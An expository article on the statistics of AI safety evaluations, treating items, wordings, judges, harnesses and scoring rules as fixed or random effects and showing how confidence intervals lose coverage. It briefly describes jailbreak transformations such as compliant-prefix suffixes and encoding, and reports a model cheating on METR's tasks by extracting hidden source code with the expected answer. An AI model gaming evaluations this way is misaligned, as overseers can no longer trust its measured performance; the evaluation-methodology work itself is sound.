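# Chosen and Sampled Conditions in AI Safety Evaluation: Fixed Effects, Random Effects and Generalisation

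## Safety evaluations and the claims drawn from them

A safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves when something could go wrong, such as when a user asks for help with a crime, a web page contains hidden instructions, or a conversation turns to self-harm. The evaluator presents a set of these situations to the system, has a person or another model score the responses, and reports a rate. Developers publish these rates when they release a model, and readers take them as evidence about how the system will behave once people use it.

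No evaluator can test every request, every phrasing of it and every product that contains the model. The rate an evaluation reports comes from a small number of conditions, but the claim people draw from it usually covers many more. In statistical terms, the conditions have fixed effects if the claim is about those conditions alone, and random effects if they stand for a wider population. Which applies depends on what the evaluation contains and what someone wants to claim from it.

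### The parts of an evaluation

One safety result can depend on many choices about how to run the test. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model) describes a test of the model as a coding agent. Anthropic wrote 61 prompts that its usage policy forbids, such as requests for malware, and ran each one ten times. The model had the standard tools and system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, but not the extra safeguards that may be present in deployment. It refused 89.00% of the time.

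An evaluator first chooses what to ask. An item is one test question or harmful request, apart from its phrasing; the wording is how someone phrases or formats the item and the instructions around it. Another evaluator could rewrite every sentence in Anthropic's 61 requests and still keep the same items. An evaluation may also include an attacker, a person or program that tries to get past the model's refusals. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats most such attacks as transformations of a base request. The attacker might add a suffix telling the model to begin with a compliant phrase, or encode the request as a string of characters. Leaving the request unchanged also counts as a transformation in this scheme, so an evaluator who uses no attacker has still made a choice about attackers.

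A model's name does not determine how it will behave, because versions change and so do the conditions under which companies run them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. It also notes that a model's outputs vary between runs even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove chance from the choice of each word. Each repeated run of the same request is therefore a new observation, and the guide recommends several runs per item.

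The harness surrounds the model and consists of the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything), the tools and the control loop. Its effect can be large. On requests that signal a risk of disordered eating, Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 harmless in 96.89% of responses through the bare programming interface, with no system prompt, and in 99.67% on claude.ai, the company's chat product. The failure rate was more than nine times higher through the bare interface.

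Finally, a person or a model has to judge which responses are unsafe. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests, and had a single judge model score them under twelve differently worded sets of instructions. All twelve contained the same definition of harm, and the responses stayed the same, but the share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Zhang had no human labels for comparison, so this experiment cannot determine which figure is closest to the truth.

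Each of these parts is a factor, meaning anything in an evaluation that could take several values. Each value is called a level, such as one particular request or one particular judge. For every factor, the evaluator tested some levels and left a great many untested.

### An invented evaluation

The running example is an invented evaluation. An evaluator writes 200 harmful requests, each in one wording, and sends each request to an assistant ten times. The assistant is one version of one model in one harness. One judge reads the 2,000 responses and marks 200 as unsafe, so the unsafe-response rate is 10%.

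| Factor | Tested levels | Some untested levels |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 200 requests | Any other harmful request a user might make |
| Wording | One for each request | A paraphrase, a translation, a different format |
| Attacker | None: the requests go in as written | A person with a known jailbreak, an automated attack program |
| Model | One version | The next version, another developer's model |
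| Harness | One system prompt and set of tools | A customer's own application, an agent with web access |
| Judge | One judge with one set of instructions | Another judge model, a human expert |
| Run | Ten for each request | The eleventh |

The 10% is an average that quite different assistants could produce. One might fail every time on 20 of the requests and never on the other 180, while another might fail once in ten tries on each of the 200. Chouldechova and colleagues saw something similar in real data. On 100 harmful prompts, raising the temperature left the average success rate of a single attempt mostly unchanged until the highest settings, but the success rates of individual prompts spread out a great deal.

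### Four claims from one number

People could draw at least four claims from the 10%, each wider than the last:

1. **"This model responds unsafely about 10% of the time to these 200 requests."** With everything else held as it was, the only untested levels are further runs.
2. **"This model responds unsafely to about 10% of harmful requests like these."** The claim now covers untested items, and untested wordings with them, since every new request arrives in words of its own.
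3. **"This assistant will respond unsafely to about 10% of the harmful requests people make of it."** Some of those people will rephrase a request after a refusal or borrow a jailbreak, so untested attackers come in, along with a much freer range of wordings.
4. **"Models of this kind respond unsafely to about 10% of harmful requests in use."** This adds untested models, including later versions of the same one, and the untested harnesses in which other companies will put them.

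The judge complicates all four. If "unsafe" means only that this judge would mark the response unsafe, the judge has no untested levels that matter. But most readers want to know whether responses are in fact unsafe. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly distinguish the criteria for a successful attack from the judge that stands in for them, and they describe the judge as often highly imperfect.

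Each claim has its own target population (all the levels, tested and untested, to which it is meant to apply) and its own estimand (the exact quantity the evaluation is meant to estimate). Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argue for making such choices explicit. NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The equivalents in a safety evaluation are test-set performance, the subject of the claim about these 200 requests, and population performance, the subject of the claim about requests like them. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not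 in generalized accuracy.

The statement that the judge marked 200 of 2,000 responses as unsafe is a description, and barring a clerical error it is true. All four claims go beyond description. Chouldechova and colleagues explain the difference by comparing attack tests with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on the old one survive for three years. The percentages describe the patients in the trial. The claim that future patients would also do better on the new treatment is inferential. The claim that the new treatment is superior is evaluative, because side effects and cost might matter as well as survival. "The assistant is safe enough to release" is also an evaluative claim, so it needs both a sound inference and an argument that the unsafe-response rate is the right thing to measure.

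Evaluators should still try to support the wide claims, because those are the useful ones. A company deciding whether to release an assistant has little use for a fact about 200 requests that its users may never make. But the wide claims need evidence about factors that the running example hardly varied.

### Standard errors, confidence intervals and coverage

The usual way of expressing how far a result might be off is easier to explain with a smaller test than the running example. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 requests at random from a very large collection of harmful ones, sends each once, and gets ten unsafe responses. The collection is the population and the 100 requests are the sample. If an unsafe response scores 1 and a safe one scores 0, the mean score is 0.10.

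The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Ten scores lie 0.9 above the mean and ninety lie 0.1 below it, so the variance is (10 × 0.81 + 90 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.09. The standard error is the typical amount by which the mean would move if the evaluator drew another 100 requests and started over. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for independent draws, the square root of the variance divided by the sample size:

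standard error = √(0.09 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

With 400 requests and the same variance it would be 1.5 points. Quadrupling the sample halves the error.

A 95% confidence interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here from 4.1% to 15.9%. The "95%" describes the procedure. If 1,000 evaluators each drew their own 100 requests and computed an interval this way, about 950 of the intervals should contain the rate for the whole collection. The share that actually contain it is the coverage. (With small samples or very rare failures the formula is only approximate, and coverage can miss 95% for that reason alone.)

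Coverage can also fail because the formula leaves out something that varies. Suppose that each of the 1,000 evaluators also writes different instructions to go around the requests, and that this choice typically moves the rate by 3 points up or down. The results now spread by √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, but every evaluator still reports a standard error of 3. If the target is the average rate over all such instructions, coverage drops to about 83%. Adding requests lowers coverage further. With 10,000 each, the reported standard error shrinks to 0.3 points, but the instructions still typically move the result by 3, so only about 15% of the intervals contain the target.

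Those figures are invented, but simulations in Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) show the same pattern. Coverage of the ordinary interval fell as the number of items grew, because adding items does not reduce the variation from the choice of wording, judge and temperature.

A related error is to count repeated runs as independent observations when generalising to other requests. Miller warns against this, since several answers to one question are not independent draws from the population of questions. The sample size in the running example is therefore not 2,000, even though there are 2,000 responses. If each request got the same verdict ten times, the 2,000 verdicts would contain no more information about other requests than 200 would. They would still contain a good deal about how the model behaves on these particular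 requests, so the same data yield two standard errors, one for claims about these requests and one for claims about the population they were drawn from.

### Crossed and nested factors

The layout of an evaluation determines which factors an analyst can tell apart. Two factors are crossed if every level of one meets every level of the other. In a worked example from the tidyverse, a family of R packages, three models each answer the same 25 questions three times, which gives 225 scores. Models and questions are crossed, so an analyst can compare the models question by question, and a question that is hard for every model does not put any one of them at a disadvantage. By Miller's formula, if two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question halves the variance of the estimated difference.

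One factor is nested in another if each of its levels occurs within a single level of the other. The three runs in the R example are nested within pairs of model and question. The second run of one question has nothing in common with the second run of the next except its number. In Anthropic's test of election-related misuse, conversations are nested in scenarios. The company wrote twelve scenarios and ran each ten times, with varying simulated users and conversation lengths, for 120 conversations. For a claim about other kinds of election misuse, the relevant sample size is closer to twelve than to 120.

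In the running example, runs and wordings are both nested in requests, and each request has only one wording. The effect of a request's content therefore can't be separated from the effect of its wording. If a request fails ten times out of ten, either could be the cause, and the evaluator can't tell which from the data.

Zhang's work uses both layouts. In the main experiment, the same judge model assessed every response under every version of the judging instructions, so differences between versions are due to the instructions. A supplementary experiment divided the twelve versions among three judge models. GLM-5 judged an average of 14.2% of responses harmful, against 7.9% and 8.6% for the other two, but it had also received all the versions that produced the highest rates in the main experiment. Its higher rate may reflect a stricter judge or stricter instructions. Zhang describes the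 design as partially confounded and does not claim to separate the two.

### Doing the evaluation again

A standard error describes how much a result would vary across hypothetical repetitions of an evaluation, which can be repeated in more than one way. A colleague who reruns the script for the invented evaluation changes only the runs, and would probably get a result close to 10%. A second team that writes its own 200 requests also changes the items and the wordings. An outside auditor might use another judge and a practised attacker, and an auditor next year would test a different model in a different product. The results would vary more under some kinds of repetition than others, and might not always centre on 10%. Before calculating an interval, an evaluator therefore has to decide what would vary in the repetitions the claim is about.

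## What makes an effect fixed or random

Statisticians have long used imagined repetitions to tell fixed effects from random ones. C. Eisenhart did so in a 1947 paper on the analysis of variance, a family of methods for dividing the variation in a set of results among its sources. *Distinguishing random and fixed factors* (2018), a collection of extracts on the subject, reprints two questions that Eisenhart recommended. The first is whether the conclusions should cover only the animals in the experiment, the herds they came from, or the whole species. The second is whether a complete repetition would use the same animals, new animals from the same herds, or new animals from new herds.

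An effect is fixed if a repetition of the study would use the same levels because the claim covers no others, and random if a repetition would draw new levels from a wider population. In the running example, the 200 requests are like animals from one herd, because one evaluator wrote them all. Requests are a random factor whether the claim is about other requests from that evaluator or about requests from all users, but the two claims concern different populations. Another 200 requests from the same evaluator would probably share the style and blind spots of the first 200.

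### The same equation under two readings

Suppose an evaluator sorts harmful requests into hazard categories, such as fraud or self-harm, and measures the unsafe-response rate in each category several times, with fresh requests each time. The simplest model of the results is

y_ij = μ + α_i + ε_ij

Here y_ij is measurement j in category i, μ is the mean rate, and α_i is the level effect, the amount by which category i lies above or below the mean. The error ε_ij is whatever remains, such as the luck of which requests the evaluator wrote. (For single verdicts of safe or unsafe, analysts usually put the same terms into a logistic regression, which keeps predicted rates between 0 and 100%. The distinction between fixed and random carries over.)

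If category is fixed, the level effects are unknown constants. Repeating the evaluation would bring new errors but the same effects, and μ is the average over the tested categories. If category is random, the level effects are draws from a distribution. Repeating the evaluation would then bring new effects as well as new errors, and μ is the average over the whole population of categories. The analyst also has to estimate σ_α, the standard deviation of the effects in that population.

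With n categories, m measurements of each, and errors with a standard deviation of σ_ε, the standard error of the average rate is

- √(σ_ε² / nm) if category is fixed
- √(σ_α² / n + σ_ε² / nm) if category is random and the population is very large.

More measurements per category reduce only the part that comes from σ_ε. The part from σ_α falls only if the evaluator tests more categories.

The fixed reading needs no assumption about how the level effects are distributed. The random reading usually comes with four:

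- The levels are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known beforehand tells one from another, so that any of them could stand in for any other.
- The effects have a mean of zero. This is true of the population by definition, since μ is the population mean, but the analyst also has to assume that the tested levels do not lean to one side.
- The effects share a common variance.
- The effects follow a normal distribution.

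Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, writes this as α_i ~ N(0, σ_α²) and presents it as a common starting point, without claiming that it suits every dataset. The normality assumption has little effect on the standard error of an average, but it matters much more when predicting how bad the worst untested category might be.

Exchangeability is the most demanding of the four in a safety evaluation, because evaluators usually know something about their categories. If the developer trained the assistant most heavily on weapons requests, an evaluator will expect a low rate there before running the evaluation. One critic, in *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"*, complained that Gelman treated effects as exchangeable without comment, and thought that random-effects models built this way make sense only in very special circumstances. That seems too pessimistic for test items, which evaluators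 often write or collect in bulk without expecting anything specific of each one, but it is a fair warning about categories. The usual remedy is to include the prior knowledge in the model, for instance with a term for how much safety training each category received, and to assume exchangeability only for the remaining differences.

### Between a sample and the whole population

The formula above for a random effect assumes a very large population of levels. Many populations in safety evaluation are small, and an evaluator may test a third of the levels or all of them.

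Cornfield and Tukey (1956), in *Average Values of Mean Squares in Factorials*, based their statistical assumptions only on how the experimenter selects the levels, not on how the things under study behave. Nelder (1977), in *A Reformulation of Linear Models*, praised that paper's insights but objected to its attempt to match fixed effects with finite populations and random effects with infinite ones. An experimenter can also draw at random from a finite population. Nelder replaced the contrast with one between complete and incomplete sampling. If the population has N levels and the sample has n, the effects are fixed when n = N and random when n < N and the experimenter draws the n levels at random.

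One formula covers both cases. Let σ² be the variance of the N level effects (with N − 1 as the divisor), and suppose the evaluator draws n of the N levels at random without replacement.

1. The N effects are deviations from their own mean, so they add up to zero. A single effect drawn at random has a variance of σ²(N − 1)/N.
2. Two draws from the same population have a slight negative correlation, since drawing a high effect leaves a lower average among the rest. The sum of all N effects is always zero and so has no variance. The N variances and N(N − 1) covariances that make up the variance of that sum must therefore cancel, which makes each covariance −σ²/N. (Nelder obtains the same value.)
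3. The variance of the mean of n draws is the sum of their n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

[nσ²(N − 1)/N − n(n − 1)σ²/N] / n² = (σ²/n) × (1 − n/N)

The term (1 − n/N) is the finite-population factor. It equals 0 when the evaluator tests every level and approaches 1 when the tested levels are a tiny part of the population. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of this factor.

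Suppose the unsafe-response rates of the hazard categories have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The choice of categories then contributes the following amounts to the standard error of the average:

| Categories tested | Categories in the target population | Calculation | Standard error from the choice of categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | (6/√12) × √(1 − 12/12) | 0 points |
| 4 | 12 | (6/√4) × √(1 − 4/12) | 2.4 points |
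| 4 | 40 | (6/√4) × √(1 − 4/40) | 2.8 points |
| 4 | Unlimited | 6/√4 | 3 points |

Despite the zero in the first row, the average over all 12 categories is still uncertain, because the evaluator measures each category with error. If each category's rate has a standard error of 4 points, that average has a standard error of 1.2 points. The standard error is 3.2 points with 4 categories drawn from the 12, and 3.6 with 4 drawn from an unlimited population. Using four times as many requests in every category would halve the 1.2 points to 0.6, but would reduce the other two standard errors only to 2.6 and 3.2.

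The table also treats the standard deviation of 6 points as known, but an evaluator with only four categories would have to estimate it from those four. If the effects are normal and the four observed rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation in an unlimited population of categories runs from about 3 to 22 points, even with no measurement error. Gelman gives the extreme case of a factor with two levels and a great deal of data on each, where the analyst knows both effects accurately but has almost no information about how much other levels would differ.

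Under Nelder's definition, inference from hand-picked levels is conditional on those levels. If an evaluator chose four of twelve categories for convenience, the population size N falls from 12 to 4. The choice of categories then adds nothing to the standard error, but only because the claim no longer covers the other eight.

### Definitions that disagree

Definitions of "fixed" and "random" differ across textbooks and papers. Gelman lists five and shows that a factor can be fixed under some and random under others. Suppose an evaluator tests all 12 categories on a list, wants to know the rate in each, and estimates the rates with a model that gives the category effects a normal distribution. The category effects are fixed under definitions based on whether the test covers every category or whether the evaluator is interested in those particular categories, but random under a definition based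 on whether the model gives the effects a probability distribution.

| An effect is random if ... | Hazard category in this evaluation |
|---|---|
| it differs from group to group | Random, because the rates differ |
| the interest is in the population and not in the levels themselves | Fixed, because the evaluator wants each category's rate |
| the tested levels are a negligible part of the population | Fixed, because the evaluator tested all 12 |
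| the analyst assumes that it is the value of a random variable | Random, because the model includes a distribution for it |
| the analyst estimates it with shrinkage | Random, because this model shrinks the estimates |

Shrinkage means pulling each level's estimate towards the overall mean. In the simple case the estimate for a category is

overall mean + w × (category's observed rate − overall mean), with w = σ_α² / (σ_α² + s²)

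where s is the standard error of the category's observed rate. Suppose one category has a rate of 22% against an overall mean of 10%, with σ_α at 6 points and s at 4. Then w is 36/52, or 0.69, and the estimate is 18.3%. Part of the 12-point gap is probably luck, and the other categories show how large the real gaps tend to be. If σ_α were infinite, w would be 1 and the category would keep its 22%, as in ordinary least squares. If σ_α were zero, w would be 0 and every category would get the same 10%.

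Gelman prefers to drop the words "fixed" and "random". He would estimate every batch of effects with shrinkage, letting the data determine how much, and call an effect constant if it is identical for all groups and varying if it can differ between them. He imagines an analyst who tests five medical treatments, believing them to be the only ones, and then learns that they belong to a larger family. The estimates for the five stay the same, but the estimated variance between them now also describes treatments that nobody has tested. He added in *Rejoinder to "Analysis of variance"* that the term "random effect" has no clear definition.

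*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) used six models and treated them as a fixed set in its main analysis. A second analysis gave each model its own baseline, drawn from a broader population of models. For one outcome, differences between models made up 36% of the variance on the regression's underlying scale, but with only six models the estimate of between-model variance is very imprecise, as the study acknowledges. In Gelman's terms, the baselines were varying, but the effect of the experimental condition (how much of the conversation a model could remember) was constant. So although the models could be called "random" in this analysis, it did not test whether the memory effect differs from one model to the next.

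Another reply to Gelman, also titled *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"*, questioned whether it is always wise to avoid the terms "fixed" and "random", since choosing between them requires knowing the design and deciding how to view the treatments. That objection is a good one for safety evaluation, because an evaluator who estimates effects with Gelman's method still has to say whether a reported average is about only the tested levels or about others too. For example, an analyst can shrink the estimates for 12 named categories without making any claim about a thirteenth.

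The definition by target population is the relevant one for this decision. It also allows the same factor to change from fixed to random with no change in the data. In the running example, item is fixed when the target is performance on the test set and random when the target is performance on the population. The individual levels of a random factor can still be of interest. In Nelder's example, measuring instruments are chosen at random from a larger set, and an experimenter may want to know about particular instruments as well as the variation among all of them. Similarly, an evaluator who generalises from 200 requests will also want to look at the ones that failed every time.

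Often nobody has a list of the population, so the evaluator needs a more practical test. Yarkoni, in *The generalizability crisis* (2020), proposes one based on replication. A factor is random if its levels can change in a replication without meaningfully altering the research question, and fixed if they have to stay the same. His example is the Stroop task, in which people respond more slowly when a colour word clashes with the colour it appears in. A psychologist can recruit new participants and still be studying the Stroop effect, but can't switch to a memory task and call the result a replication. Yarkoni accepts that no two occasions are identical, so strictly speaking no factor is fixed. He treats the choice as a practical one between two idealisations.

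### Temperature

A model's temperature settings are more like doses of a drug than random draws from a population of settings. An evaluator who tests the settings 0, 0.5 and 1 knows their order in advance, and someone who has seen the rates at 0 and 1 has some idea of the rate at 0.5. The settings are therefore not exchangeable, and the natural thing to estimate is a curve of the rate against temperature.

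Messing likewise treats temperature as a fixed effect in a model of evaluation pipelines, but treats items and prompt variants as random effects so that the estimand covers all the items and prompts an evaluator might have drawn.

A claim can still extend to many temperatures, for example when customers choose their own. Suppose the unsafe-response rates at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 1 are 8%, 10% and 16%, and customers send 20%, 30% and 50% of their requests at those settings. The rate in use is 0.2 × 8 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 16, or 12.6%, while the unweighted average is 11.3%. Temperature is still a fixed effect, with each setting weighted by how often customers use it. An evaluator who instead drew settings at random from usage logs would be estimating the same 12.6%.

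The effect of temperature may also differ between requests. Some requests might become much riskier at a high temperature and others not at all. When the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, the two factors interact. New requests would bring new differences, so Messing treats the interaction of item and temperature as random even though temperature itself is fixed. Nelder gives the general rule that if either factor is random, a fixed interaction between them makes no sense. So if a comparison of two temperatures is meant to apply to other requests, its uncertainty includes uncertainty from the choice of requests.

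### Language

If a company offers an assistant in English, French and Hindi, and the evaluator tests all three, language is a fixed effect and the choice of languages adds nothing to the standard error. To claim that the assistant is safe in any language, the evaluator would have to treat the tested languages as a sample of all languages. But languages are hard to treat as exchangeable, because evaluators already know that models see far more English than Yoruba in training. A more defensible design would group languages by how much training text exists for each and draw at random within the groups, so that the evaluator assumes exchangeability only among languages with similar amounts of text.

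The average also needs a definition. Suppose 90% of conversations are in English, with an unsafe-response rate of 8%, and 10% are in Welsh, with a rate of 20%. The rate per conversation is 9.2%, but the average over the two languages is 14%. A regulator concerned about Welsh speakers might want the 20% figure instead.

The running example treated a translation as one more untested wording. That is enough if the evaluator wants the average over all the ways people phrase a request, since language can then be treated as one reason phrasings differ. But if the claim is about particular languages, language has to be a separate factor. Nelder's model assumes that the analyst adds a new factor whenever a group of levels needs to be distinguished from the rest.

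### Hazard category

The list of 12 hazard categories has a real counterpart in *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Its categories include violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, privacy, defamation, and suicide and self-harm. Its documentation restricts the interpretation of results to specific hazard categories and use cases. On that interpretation, n equals N, the categories are fixed, and their choice adds nothing to the standard error.

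But MLCommons also plans to cover more hazard categories in later versions, so the 12 are not all the hazards there are and could be considered a sample. Gelman cites the 50 US states as a case where the finite population seems more meaningful than a larger, hypothetical one. A critic replied, in a further *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"*, that someone looking for a more general law is likely to treat even all 50 states as part of a larger population. An evaluator who wants to know how well a model's refusals hold up against harmful requests of any kind is likely to treat the 12 categories the same way.

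A working group chose AILuminate's 12 categories, presumably because they seemed important, rather than drawing them at random. The figures of 2.4 and 3 points in the worked example depend on a random draw, so neither describes how far this benchmark's average might be from the average over all hazards. The choice of categories adds no standard error to a claim about those 12 alone. A claim about hazards in general needs a further argument that the 12 resemble the rest, because the sampling formula can't support it alone.

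### The scoring rule

A scoring rule determines what counts as success or failure, and changing it can move a result more than any of the factors above. METR (2026), which evaluates the capabilities of AI models, found this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

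METR's standard rule counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding these attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, partly because no data remained for several of the informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

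The scoring rule is a fixed effect because each of the three rules produces a different estimand. Counting cheating as failure measures how long a task the model can complete without cheating, and counting it as success measures how long a task it can pass by any means. Excluding the attempts in which METR detected cheating means that the model's own behaviour helps to select the data. By Yarkoni's test, a replication under another rule would be a study of a different question. Averaging the results as if the rules were draws from a population would give a mean of at least 117 hours, which would be no use for answering any question someone might ask about the model. Evaluators should instead report a separate result for each rule they consider.

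The confidence intervals fit this reading. The interval under METR's standard rule ends at 40 hours, below the 71 hours METR got by excluding the cheating. It describes uncertainty about the time horizon under one rule and is not meant to cover the choice of rule.

METR says that its result depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating. Two careful reviewers using the same definition might disagree about a particular run. If the claim is meant to hold regardless of who reviews the runs, reviewer is a random factor, even though the rule is fixed. METR also believes that the prompts in the harness and the wording of the task instructions can influence how often a model cheats. An evaluator who settles on the standard rule would therefore still need to test more than one wording before claiming that 11.3 hours holds for other wordings.

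## The fixed-effect fallacy

An evaluator might test an assistant under one system prompt, calculate a confidence interval from the spread of results across requests, and claim that the interval holds for system prompts in general. This is an example of the fixed-effect fallacy, which means treating a factor as fixed in the analysis but as random in the conclusion. Psychologists first described it in experiments on words, and they still disagree about how much it matters.

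### The argument

The case against this evaluator runs as follows:

1. The claim covers levels of a factor that nobody tested.
2. The result would differ from one level to another.
3. The statistical model contains no variance for those differences.
4. The confidence interval is therefore too narrow for the claim.

Few analysts would say outright that the differences have no variance, but Yarkoni points out that they imply it when they leave the factor out. An analyst who treats only the participants as random assumes that the stimuli, the instructions and the experimenter make exactly no difference. Similarly, an evaluator who calculates a standard error for the running example from its 200 requests alone assumes that another judge or system prompt would not change the 10% result.

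Yarkoni illustrates the consequence with 20 simulated experiments on the Stroop effect. Each had 20 new participants who completed 200 trials apiece, and the true average effect was the same every time. When he analysed the trials without allowing for differences between people, the intervals were so narrow that most of the other experiments' estimates fell well outside each experiment's interval. When he added a random effect for participants, the intervals had about the right width.

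The narrower model would still suit a claim about those 20 people alone. An evaluator can therefore avoid the conclusion by narrowing the claim, showing that the untested levels would give much the same result, or adding the missing variance to the model.

### Nouns and verbs

Coleman raised the problem in 1964, and Clark named it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell Coleman's thought experiment about two experimenters. One believes that people do a task such as typing better with nouns than with verbs, and the other believes the opposite. In fact, English nouns and verbs as a whole do not differ. Each experimenter draws some nouns and verbs at random, tests a group of people on them, and finds a significant difference in the direction that experimenter expected.

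Both experimenters may be right about their own words. Suppose typing times vary between words with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. If an experimenter draws 20 nouns and 20 verbs, the two averages will typically differ by 50 × √(2/20), or about 16 milliseconds, because of which words were drawn. With enough participants, the part of the standard error that comes from participants might be only 3 milliseconds. An analyst who used only that part would find a significant difference in about 71% of such experiments, half of them favouring nouns and half favouring verbs. Yarkoni suggests that literatures of "mixed results" could arise this way, even though each study looks solid by itself.

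The usual test in these experiments, called F1, starts by averaging each participant's scores over the words. The psychologist then compares the difference between conditions with the amount by which that difference varies from participant to participant. A second test, F2, swaps the roles, averaging over participants and comparing the difference with the variation between words. Clark recommended a statistic called min F′, which allows for both kinds of variation at once:

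1 / min F′ = 1 / F1 + 1 / F2

F1 and F2 each divide the same effect by one source of noise, while min F′ divides it by the sum of the two. Many researchers instead treated an effect as established if F1 and F2 were both significant. Suppose F1 is 6 and F2 is 5, in an experiment where anything above about 4 is significant. Both are significant, but min F′ is 30/11, or about 2.7, which is not. In a real example from Schuurman's (2011) seminar slides, an effect was significant by F1 and marginally significant by F2, but min F′ gave a p-value of 0.195.

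Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to estimate how often each test finds an effect that isn't there. In extreme cases, the error rates of F1 and F2 were at least ten times the intended rate, so a test with an intended rate of 5% would find a nonexistent effect at least half the time. Requiring both tests to be significant still left the error rate above the intended level. But min F′ was very conservative when words varied little or when the treatment affected all participants about equally, so it would miss many real effects.

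Forster and Dickinson proposed testing for variation between items first, then using the result to choose the main test. But with few items, the first test could easily miss variation that matters. Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, argues for replacing the separate tests, and statistics such as min F′, with a multilevel model, a type of mixed model (a regression with both fixed and random effects). It can include random effects for both participants and items, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between the two.

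### Why more data makes the error worse

The invented coverage figures given earlier, 83% with 100 requests and 15% with 10,000, come from a short calculation. Each evaluator puts one set of instructions around all n requests, and the choice of instructions typically moves the unsafe-response rate 3 percentage points above or below its 10% average.

1. The choice of requests contributes a variance of s² = 0.1 × 0.9 / n to the measured rate, as in the ordinary formula.
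2. The choice of instructions contributes σ² = 0.03². This part doesn't depend on n, because all the requests share one set of instructions.
3. The measured rate therefore has a standard deviation of √(s² + σ²), but the evaluator reports a standard error of s.
4. The reported interval extends 1.96s on either side of the measured rate. It contains 10% only if the measured rate is within 1.96s of 10%.
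5. Measured in true standard deviations, that distance is 1.96 × s / √(s² + σ²). If the errors are normal, the coverage is the probability that a standard normal variable falls within that distance of zero.

With 100 requests the distance is 1.96 × 3/4.24, or 1.39, and with 10,000 it is 0.195. The table gives the resulting coverage for these two sample sizes and two in between.

| Requests | Reported standard error | True standard error | Coverage of the "95%" interval |
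|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 4.2 points | 83% |
| 400 | 1.5 points | 3.4 points | 62% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 3.1 points | 45% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 3.0 points | 15% |

Adding requests improves the estimate slightly, lowering its true standard error from 4.2 points to 3.0, but the interval shrinks much faster than the error. Once n is large, quadrupling the number of requests roughly halves the interval's coverage, a pattern that also appears in Messing's simulations of evaluation pipelines. If the evaluator had written new instructions for every request, the effects of the instructions would average out along with those of the requests, and the ordinary interval would be about right.

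The same calculation gives the false-alarm rate. Suppose two assistants have the same average rate over all instructions, but an evaluator tests each under different instructions. The ordinary test will find a significant difference 17% of the time with 100 requests per assistant, and 85% of the time with 10,000.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny extended the argument to social psychology in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). Citing their work and two later papers, Yarkoni reports that test statistics inflated by up to 300% are not uncommon, and that under realistic assumptions many studies could have false-positive rates above 60%. An inflation of 300% would turn a test statistic of 1, which chance easily produces, into a 4. He adds that the false-positive rate approaches 100% in theory when an experiment has very many participants, very few stimuli and large differences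 between the stimuli. An evaluation with 10,000 requests and one system prompt has a similar design, with requests in place of participants and the system prompt in place of the stimuli.

### Matched and counterbalanced items

After Clark's paper, many psychologists began routinely running a separate item test. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argued that this was unnecessary in many experiments, because F1 is the correct test when the experimenter has controlled the variation between items by matching or counterbalancing. They agreed that two significant tests do not guarantee a general result, and pointed out that Clark had never recommended the practice.

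Matching means choosing items that are similar across conditions in properties that might affect the result, such as word length. In a counterbalanced experiment, every item appears in every condition, usually with different participants. An unusually difficult word therefore slows responses in both conditions, and its effect cancels out when the experimenter compares them. As summarised in Schuurman's slides, the advice is to use F1 if the items were carefully matched or counterbalanced, and min F′ if this was impossible or might have gone wrong.

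The reply is sound for the overall difficulty of items, which counterbalancing removes, but not for interactions. If the treatment slows responses to some words and speeds up responses to others, its average effect still depends on which words the experimenter chose. Nouns and verbs can't be counterbalanced at all, because a word can't be moved from one condition to the other. Psychologists can only match them on properties that someone has measured.

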